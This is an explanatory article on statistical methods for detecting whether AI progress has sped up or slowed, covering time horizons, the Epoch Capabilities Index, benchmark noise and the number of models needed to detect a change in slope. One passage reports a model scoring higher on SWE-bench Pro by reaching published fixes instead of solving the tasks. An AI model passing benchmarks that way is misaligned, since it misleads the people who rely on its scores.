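# Detecting a change in the rate of AI progress: statistical power and structural-break tests

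## What counts as a change in the rate of AI progress, and what data could show it?

Researchers track AI progress by scoring each new model and plotting the scores against release dates. On the most common measures, the points lie close to a straight line, called the trend, when plotted on a suitable scale. The rate of progress is the slope of this line, or how much the measure rises in a year. A claim that AI progress has sped up, slowed or stalled is a claim that this slope has changed. Statisticians call the date of such a change a structural break and have tests for finding one. These tests need data, but the AI series are short, often covering a dozen or two models over a few years. Some of those models fall well off the line for reasons unrelated to the pace of the field.

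People drew opposite conclusions from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *New Scientist* ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected this and similar headlines to dispute them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of tasks that take skilled humans 2 hours 17 minutes. This task length is called the model's time horizon. OpenAI's o3, released not quite four months earlier, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. The forum user tdko, who posted these figures, considered the corresponding figure for 80% success "strong evidence" against a well-known forecast of ever-faster growth. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) continued to extrapolate a doubling of the time horizon every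 170 days.

Whether GPT-5 fell below the trend depends on which trend one draws. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the study that introduced the time horizon, found a doubling every 212 days since 2019, but every 104 days among the models of 2024 alone. Start from o3, and the slow line predicts about 2 hours 13 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR measured. The fast line predicts about 3 hours 15 minutes, and GPT-5 misses that by 30%. Now add the uncertainty. METR (2026) gave its historical error bars as about a factor of 2 in each direction, so GPT-5's true value could lie anywhere from roughly 1 hour 10 minutes to 4 and a half hours. Both predictions fit inside. (Errors are correlated between models, which makes comparisons somewhat tighter than this, though not by much.)

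The same problem arises with apparent speed-ups. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, double the estimate for the previous leader two months earlier, which looked like a sharp speed-up. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed to METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, whose lower end is below the previous leader's estimate. He concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

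### Benchmarks, time horizons and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a score from 0% to 100%. A single benchmark makes a poor ruler for long-run progress. A weak model and a very weak one both score near zero, a strong and a very strong one both score near the top, and models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assumes that

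$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, which is different from the trend's slope, determines how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score increases from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

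The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model has scores on the benchmarks of both. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the roughly linear rise in capability they found over time was not built into the method.

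The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, though. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every benchmark slope is halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, those two models stood at about 1.81 and 2.65, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points a year on the index's scale. Epoch AI notes that absolute slopes are meaningless, but that a slope twice as steep as before does indicate faster progress.

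Even that last step depends on the shape of the curve. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals and the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. A scale that kept the same order but was stretched at the top would turn a straight trend into an upward bend without changing any benchmark result. A comparison with METR's measure, which has human working time as its unit, is somewhat reassuring. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), and at the launch of the index, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

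To compute a time horizon, METR first has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one-second decisions to projects of about 30 hours; by March 2026 METR (2026) counted about 230. METR then runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve of the same S-shape to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

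Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$, the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a log scale of task length, so it also implies 20% success at around four hours.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system works on its own. It also doesn't mark a sharp boundary between tasks a system can and can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in mid-2026. In November 2026, it published an update,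 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the simplest of the three to define. It measures an input, so its growth can slow while capabilities keep improving at the same rate, or the reverse. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year.

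### Why the logarithm

If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it grows by one hour in the first seven months, two hours in the next seven, and four hours in the seven after that. On a linear axis this looks like a speed-up, although the doubling time never changed. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. A doubling time of 212 days is a slope of 1.7 doublings per year. Halving the doubling time doubles the slope to 3.4.

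A logarithmic scale also makes errors comparable across short and long horizons. An error of a factor of 2 means 5 to 20 minutes around a 10-minute horizon and 5 to 20 hours around a 10-hour one, and both ranges cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis. This suits the usual way of fitting a line, which counts a miss of a given size equally wherever it occurs. Training compute is also best plotted on a logarithmic scale because Ho and colleagues expect capability to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute within a family of models that share a training recipe, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability.

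ECI scores do not need to be converted to logarithms. They already rise roughly linearly with time, and because the scale's zero is arbitrary, their logarithms would have no clear meaning.

Whether progress has slowed depends partly on this choice of scale. If the horizon grew by four hours every seven months from now on, progress would be steady when measured in hours but would slow markedly when measured in doublings. METR compared linear, exponential and still faster (hyperbolic) growth for the models of 2019 to early 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A constant doubling time is therefore the reasonable starting assumption, and a change of pace is a departure from it.

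### Four patterns that begin alike

The table shows four possible futures for an invented index that has risen by 1 point a month and stands at 150. Models typically score about 2 points above or below the trend, and this typical distance is called the residual scatter. If the rate doesn't change, the trend will reach 156 after six months and 174 after two years.

| Months from now | Unchanged trend, with scatter | Level shift of 3 points | Slope 50% steeper | Gradual curvature |
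|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 154 | 155 | 153 | 152.2 |
| 4 | 155 | 157 | 156 | 154.7 |
| 6 | 159 | 159 | 159 | 157.5 |
| 12 | 161 | 165 | 168 | 168 |
| 24 | 175 | 177 | 186 | 198 |

In the first future, the trend has not changed. Three models in a row scored above the line by luck, which is at least as likely as three heads in a row, and later models fell back to it. In the second, a one-time improvement raised scores by 3 points, and progress then continued at its old pace. In the third, the rate of progress rises permanently from 1 point a month to 1.5. In the last, the rate rises a little every month, doubling over the first year, so the change has no single date.

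Through the first six months, all the columns are less than 3 points apart. The last three columns show trends without scatter, but real models would also vary around those trends by about 2 points. An analyst with three new models could defend any of the four readings. After two years, the columns are up to 23 points apart. The same arithmetic with the signs reversed describes a slowdown, which is equally hard to see in its first six months.

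The distinction matters most for forecasts. A level shift of 3 points leaves the field permanently three months ahead of schedule. The steeper slope puts it a year ahead after two years, and the lead keeps growing. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, conceded that public models alone could support a one-time level shift at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but argued that unreleased internal models rule this out.

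Curvature is even harder to identify, because many kinds of curve bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate shapes on four measures of capability. Several upward-bending shapes did well on the same data, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A coming plateau is also hard to identify, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. METR notes that small differences in the data at that stage lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

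### What a test can and cannot report

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that an analyst keeps unless the data give strong evidence against it. In a test for a change in the rate of progress, the null hypothesis is that the data follow a single straight line, plus random scatter. The analyst calculates the size of apparent change that scatter alone would often produce, and reports a "significant" change only if the observed one is larger.

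The false positive rate is the probability that a test reports a change when there is none; analysts commonly set it at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size when that change is real. With the same data, increasing a test's power also raises its false positive rate. Ho and colleagues found this trade-off in simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Suppose the pace doubles in one period out of ten. Over 100 periods, even if a test with a 38% false positive rate detected every doubling, it would give 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. A test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would give 8 correct alarms and 4 or 5 false ones.

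A confidence interval expresses uncertainty as a range. Over many data sets, 95% intervals computed by a sound method contain the true value 95% of the time. For the frontier slope of 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues give an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The minimum detectable change is the smallest change in slope that an analyst could detect in a given series with a stated power, usually 80%. It depends on the number of models, the time they span and their scatter around the trend, and analysts can estimate it before testing for a change.

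A finding of "no significant change" may mean that the rate of progress did not change, or that the data could not have shown a change. One of Epoch AI's four measures, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no sign of the acceleration that appeared in the other three. Epoch AI suggested that this was because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But the index also had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), which gave it "limited statistical power to detect a break".

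The width of the interval distinguishes these cases. Two analysts might each divide the new slope by the old one and get 1.1, the first with an interval of 0.9 to 1.3 and the second with an interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Neither has found a significant change, but the first can exclude both a halving and a doubling of the pace, which is evidence of continuity. The second can exclude neither, and so has no more reason to announce steady progress than to announce a slowdown.

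## How noisy is one model's score?

The smallest change in slope that an analyst can detect depends on how far models typically lie from the trend, and part of that distance is error in the scores. Suppose a model solves 250 of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark. It would get a somewhat different score on 500 other tasks of the same kind. Its score would also differ somewhat if it were given the same 500 tasks again, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The score also depends on the prompt, the software around the model, the amount of text it is allowed to write and the computer it runs on. The grading program may also reject some correct solutions or accept some wrong ones.

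### The sample of questions

Few people care whether a model can solve 500 particular tasks. They care about coding ability, and the tasks are a sample of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. If the model would answer a fraction $p$ of the whole pool correctly, and the benchmark has $n$ independent questions, the score will typically miss $p$ by

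$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 50%, the binomial standard error is 7.1 percentage points on a 50-question benchmark and 2.2 points on a 500-question one. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 36% to 64% on the smaller benchmark and from 46% to 54% on the larger one.

These errors are large next to the pace of the field. Given how steeply scores rise with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an error of 7 points is worth about 1.5 index points on ARC-AGI and 3.5 on WeirdML, or between six weeks and three months of progress. (The index averages over many benchmarks, which reduces the error.)

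The formula doesn't apply when only the exact questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a list of important open problems (both examples are from Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Trends in AI capability concern a wider ability than answering one set of questions, so an analysis of them has to include the error from sampling questions.

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. Many benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation to be accurate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models of known ability. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true ability only 92.5% of the time. The formula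 fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero. For a model that solved none of 30 problems, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 11%.

This failure is a problem when fitting trends. Early models score near 0% on a hard benchmark and late ones near 100%, so the recipe gives the narrowest error bars at the two ends of the series, where points have the most influence on the slope.

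The binomial formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. If a model misreads a passage, it may miss all ten questions about it. Miller computed the standard error for a reading benchmark, DROP, with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. It was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. In general, if each source supplies $m$ questions, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of about

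$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. If $\rho$ is 0, ten questions from one source count as ten. If it is 1, they count as one.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this noise on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The ordinary error bars were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with 10. Resampling whole templates, a standard correction, raised the 51% only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ.

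The effect is sometimes smaller. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 real software problems from just 12 code repositories, but Qiu found that differences between repositories typically explained only 3.4% of the variation. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 randomly chosen tasks and 9.0 points when all 40 came from two repositories. METR's 228 tasks are also grouped, into 79 families.

### More runs or more tasks

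A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each token partly at random. A tester can average out this randomness by running every task several times. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task. $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much single attempts vary around that chance. More tasks reduce both parts, while more runs reduce only the second.

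In an example by Miller, the model's chances of success are spread evenly across tasks between 0% and 100%. $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is then 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/6. Their sum, 1/4, equals $p(1-p)$ at 50%, so the binomial standard error of a single run already includes the run-to-run noise. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Runs of each task | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
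| 1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Repeating the same 50 tasks any number of times gives a score no more precise than running 150 different tasks once. Running the same 500 tasks ten times takes 5,000 attempts and leaves an error of 1.4 points, whereas attempting 5,000 different tasks once each would leave an error of 0.7 points.

On a small benchmark, a model's score can vary by several points from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. They used three mathematics benchmarks, including AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. They describe the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure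 is probably the distance between extreme runs, since 30 independent problems cannot give a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. When they later retested more models with ten seeds each, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was between 3 and 9 points for every model that scored above 20%. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it was mostly below 2 points.

Noise this large can look like progress. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the model they started from, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. On AIME'24, the starting model averaged 28.7% and the first OpenRS model 28.9%. One other model trained from the same starting model, DeepScaleR, did improve on it, scoring 37.0% on AIME'24 and leading by a similar margin on the next year's problems.

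Coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, are noisy too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools) and two temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. They calculated that at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account only for run-to-run noise, so they are enough to establish which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but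 not which is better at coding tasks in general.

Runs at temperature 0 still differed in these experiments, although in theory they should be identical. Tiny rounding differences inside the computer can change a token, which then changes everything after it. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", they looked for the faulty code in different ways, and only one of them solved the task. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what is being measured. The score of the model DeepSWE-preview, for example, fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

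Even if a temperature of 0 removed the run-to-run noise, the score might be no more precise. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a model that always gives its likelier answer gets each question either right on every run or wrong on every run. $V_{\text{runs}}$ falls to zero, but $V_{\text{tasks}}$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and reruns can no longer reduce it.

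The variance from the choice of tasks and the variance between runs add up to the total, so the published figures for coding agents allow a rough split. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, scored 63.5% in its better harness, which gives a binomial standard error of 2.2 points. Its run-to-run standard deviation was 1.1 points, so unlimited reruns would reduce the error only to 1.9 points. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, so unlimited reruns would reduce its error from 2.1 to 1.5 points.

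METR's data contain even less run-to-run noise for reruns to average out. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, most of them with repeated runs. In 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task, the model succeeded every time or failed every time. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and on how long the task takes humans.

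Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, and it attempts each task six times. If it had a 50% chance on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. If it instead had a 95% chance on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half, the average would still be 50%, but all six runs would have the same result on about 74% of tasks. The runs are independent, but their results often match because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a given model. The first run or two usually reveal which kind of task it is.

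Further runs of that task then add little information about the model's general ability. An analyst who counts every run as a separate piece of evidence will get error bars that are too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give less weight to each run when a model has attempted the same task many times. A tester with money for 1,000 more attempts would learn much more from new tasks, although a new task costs more than a rerun because someone has to write it and people have to be timed on it. (The shortage of independent tasks is also one reason for the wide intervals on individual time horizons.)

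Reruns are more useful when more tasks lie near the model's limit. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, given five attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, solved 15.5% of the tasks every time and never solved 47.1%. The remaining 37% had mixed results, compared with 17% of METR's sets of runs. The sets differ in size, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers report the intraclass correlation next to each score. Here runs are grouped by task, just as questions are grouped by source, so a value near 1 means that reruns add almost no information.

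### Two models on the same questions

Claims about progress compare models, and the difference between two scores can be more precise than either score. If models A and B answer the same $n$ questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \frac{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when both models tend to succeed on the same questions. Question difficulty then affects both scores in the same way, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

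Suppose that model A solves 250 of 500 tasks and model B solves 265, a lead of 3 points. If they took different tests of 500 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If they took the same test, the standard error depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If B alone solved 70 and A alone solved 55, it is 2.2 points, and the lead could still be luck. If B alone solved 25 and A alone solved 10, it is 1.2 points, and a lead of two and a half standard errors is unlikely to be luck. Both same-test cases produce the same headline scores, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell which one applies.

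Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For two models near 50% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points instead of 3.2. Detecting a difference with 80% power requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6.3 points here. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,200 tasks with one run each. Miller arrived at 969 questions for the same purpose, assuming no run-to-run noise at all. (His stated assumptions actually give 727, because he subtracts too little for the correlation between the models.)

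Reruns help much more in paired comparisons, where two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference must be 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many runs per question. In most paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

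This result is consistent with the finding that METR's reruns are largely redundant, because that finding is about one model's score and this one is about comparing two models. The main source of error in one model's score is the large differences in difficulty between tasks, and reruns can't reduce it. When two similar models are compared, most of that error cancels, but run-to-run noise remains because it is independent between the models. Reruns are therefore much more useful for finding out which of two close models is ahead than for measuring how capable either one is.

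A trend on a single fixed benchmark gets part of the same benefit. If the benchmark contains unusually easy tasks, every model scores higher, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. The slope is distorted only if the tasks happen to favour newer or older models. A series loses this protection when its models were scored on different tests, or on the same test under different conditions.

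### Harnesses, computers and graders

Differences in test conditions can be much larger than the random errors, and more runs or more tasks won't average them out. The clearest example is the choice of harness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 34.9% with the other, a gap about 20 times the run-to-run standard deviation.

On the small mathematics benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that leaving out a model's usual prompt format lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. A tighter limit on output tokens also lowered scores, because it cut off long solutions before the answer. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Seed noise probably explains part of that gap. With ten runs per cluster, the study's default, it would typically put about 4 points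 between the highest and lowest of the five averages.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) isolated the effect of computing resources on a model's score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory or processing power.

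As resources rose to three times the recommended level, the share of attempts that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, crashes fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The higher limits had made the test easier by letting the model succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about score differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

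Models' scores on the same benchmark sometimes come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

Graders also make mistakes. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified and concluded that flaws in its design, together with contamination (models having seen the material in training), had left it without a meaningful signal about coding ability. If a grader rejects a fraction $f$ of correct solutions and accepts a fraction $g$ of wrong ones, a model that truly solves a fraction $p$ will score

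$$p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

With $f$ at 10% and $g$ at zero, a model that solves 50% of the tasks scores 45%, and a perfect model scores 90%. Every gain looks a tenth smaller than it is. Scores also level off at 90%, which an analyst who expects a ceiling of 100% could mistake for a slowdown in progress. Scores can also be too high, because a model may find the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to published fixes.

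Errors of this kind mostly shift the whole series if the conditions stay the same for every model, but a change in conditions partway through can distort the trend. For example, removing the resource caps between two models could add 6 points to every later score, which would look like a level shift in AI progress.

### Error that money can remove

Testers can reduce all these errors by writing more tasks, running them more often, fixing their graders, and retesting old models whenever the set-up changes, though this takes time and money. But even a perfectly measured model would not lie exactly on the trend. Developers release small, cheap models as well as large ones, train some mainly for coding and others for conversation, and bring some out months earlier than others. Better testing measures these real differences more exactly but does not remove them.

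An analyst who fits a line sees the two kinds of scatter combined:

$$s_{\text{total}}^2 = s_{\text{real}}^2 + s_{\text{evaluation}}^2$$

In the invented index used earlier, models typically lie 2 points from the trend. If evaluation error contributes 1 point, real differences between models contribute 1.7, because the squares of the two contributions add up to the square of the total. Using four times as many tasks would halve the evaluation error but reduce the total only from 2 points to 1.8, and even perfect tests would leave 1.7. After that, the only way to measure the slope more precisely is to wait for more models.

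## How many models, over how many months, does it take to detect a change?

The time needed to detect a change of pace depends on how far the change moves new models off the old trend, relative to their usual scatter around it. The examples below use an index that rises 15 points a year, with a residual scatter of 2 points. That pace is realistic, since Epoch AI estimated that the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Halving the pace from 15 would roughly undo that speed-up.

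### One disappointing model

Suppose progress stops completely on the day of the latest release. A model released three months later would fall 3.75 points below the trend, which is just under two standard deviations of the scatter. Even if the trend had continued, about one model in 16 would land at least that far above or below it. A model released after six months without progress would fall 7.5 points below the trend. That is nearly four standard deviations, a gap that would almost never happen by chance.

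These figures assume that the analyst knows exactly where the trend lies. In practice, the analyst has fitted it to past models, and the fitted line has errors of its own. A prediction interval allows for these errors as well as for the scatter of the new model. For a model released at time $t_0$, it is

$$\hat{y}(t_0) \pm c\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t_0-\bar t)^2}{S}}, \qquad S=\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2$$

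Here $\hat{y}(t_0)$ is the height of the fitted line, $s$ is the residual scatter, $n$ is the number of past models and $\bar t$ is their average release date. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, $1/n$ for the error in the line's height, and the last term for the error in its slope, which matters more the further ahead the analyst looks. For a 95% interval, $c$ is close to 2 with many past models and larger with few, because the scatter itself is then uncertain.

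With 12 past models, released one every month and a half, the prediction interval extends 5.4 points below the trend line three months after the last model and 5.8 points below it after six months. If progress stalls, the next model's expected score is well inside the interval after three months, reaches the lower limit after about four and a half, and is outside it after six. At four and a half months, the analyst has only an even chance of noticing the stall, because the model's actual score is as likely to fall above the limit as below it.

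Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record model on the ECI. The interval is based on a trend fitted to the 13 record models from o1-mini, released in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The trend rises 14 points a year, and the records typically lie about 1.2 points from it. On the date of the last record, the interval ran from 3 points below the trend to 5 points above it. This is wider than the scatter alone would make it because Epoch AI also accounts for errors in the models' scores, by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index.

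GPT-5 Pro, one of these 13 records, could easily have passed for the start of a slowdown. It came out in October 2025 and scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 had two months earlier. It lies 2.2 points below the line, further than any other record in the series, though still inside the interval. Two months later, GPT-5.2 Pro was back on the line. (Epoch AI fitted this line afterwards, with the later models included. An analyst working in October 2025 would have had only six earlier points and a wider interval.)

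A prediction interval applies only to models like those the analyst used to fit the line. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146.3 in March 2026, more than 12 points below the record trend. It fell short because it is small, so its score is not evidence that progress in the field slowed.

### How precisely a few models fix the slope

One low score could also come from a level shift. To find a change of pace, the analyst has to estimate the slope of the models released since the supposed change and compare it with the old slope. The usual estimate, by least squares, is

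$$\hat b=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{S}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$. This is a weighted sum of the scores, in which each score has the weight $(t_i-\bar t)/S$. If the models stray from the trend independently of each other, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the sum is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights add up to $S/S^2$, or $1/S$, so

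$$\text{SE}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{S}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Each model adds the square of its distance from the average date. A model released six months from that date therefore adds 36 times as much as one released a month from it. Among the 13 ECI records, the first three supply half of the total. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.6 points a year for that series, which is small next to a slope of 14, mainly because the series covers 21 months. (The real uncertainty is larger, since the formula takes no account of errors that the scores share.)

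The table gives the approximate standard error of the slope, in points a year, for evenly spaced models with a scatter of 2 points.

| Number of models | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Doubling the time span halves the error in the estimated slope, while doubling the number of models reduces it by only 29%. Four models over two years therefore estimate the slope as precisely as 16 models over one year. Eight models released within a single month would leave an error of about 29 points a year, which is too large to measure a slope of 15.

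Models released together help the least in detecting a change. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day in July 2026, and they scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. These scores provide some information about the height of the trend on that date and a good deal about how OpenAI divides its models by size, but none about the slope without models from other dates. Because all three came from one developer at the same time, whatever made one better or worse than expected may well have affected the others.

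### From the error of a slope to a waiting time

Let $D$ be the change in slope, and suppose for now that the analyst knows the old slope and the date of the supposed change. At the 5% level, an estimated change is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that large, the estimate would exceed this threshold only half the time. For the estimate to exceed it 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The minimum detectable change is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

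Now suppose that developers release $r$ models a year, evenly spaced. After $T$ years there are $rT$ of them. The squared distances from the average date have a mean of $T^2/12$, so $S$ is about $rT^3/12$. Setting $D$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $T$ gives

$$T=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{12}}{D\sqrt r}\right)^{2/3}$$

If the pace halves from 15 to 7.5 points a year, with 8 models released a year and a scatter of 2 points, $T$ is 0.94 years, or about 11 months. By then, seven or eight new models are out.

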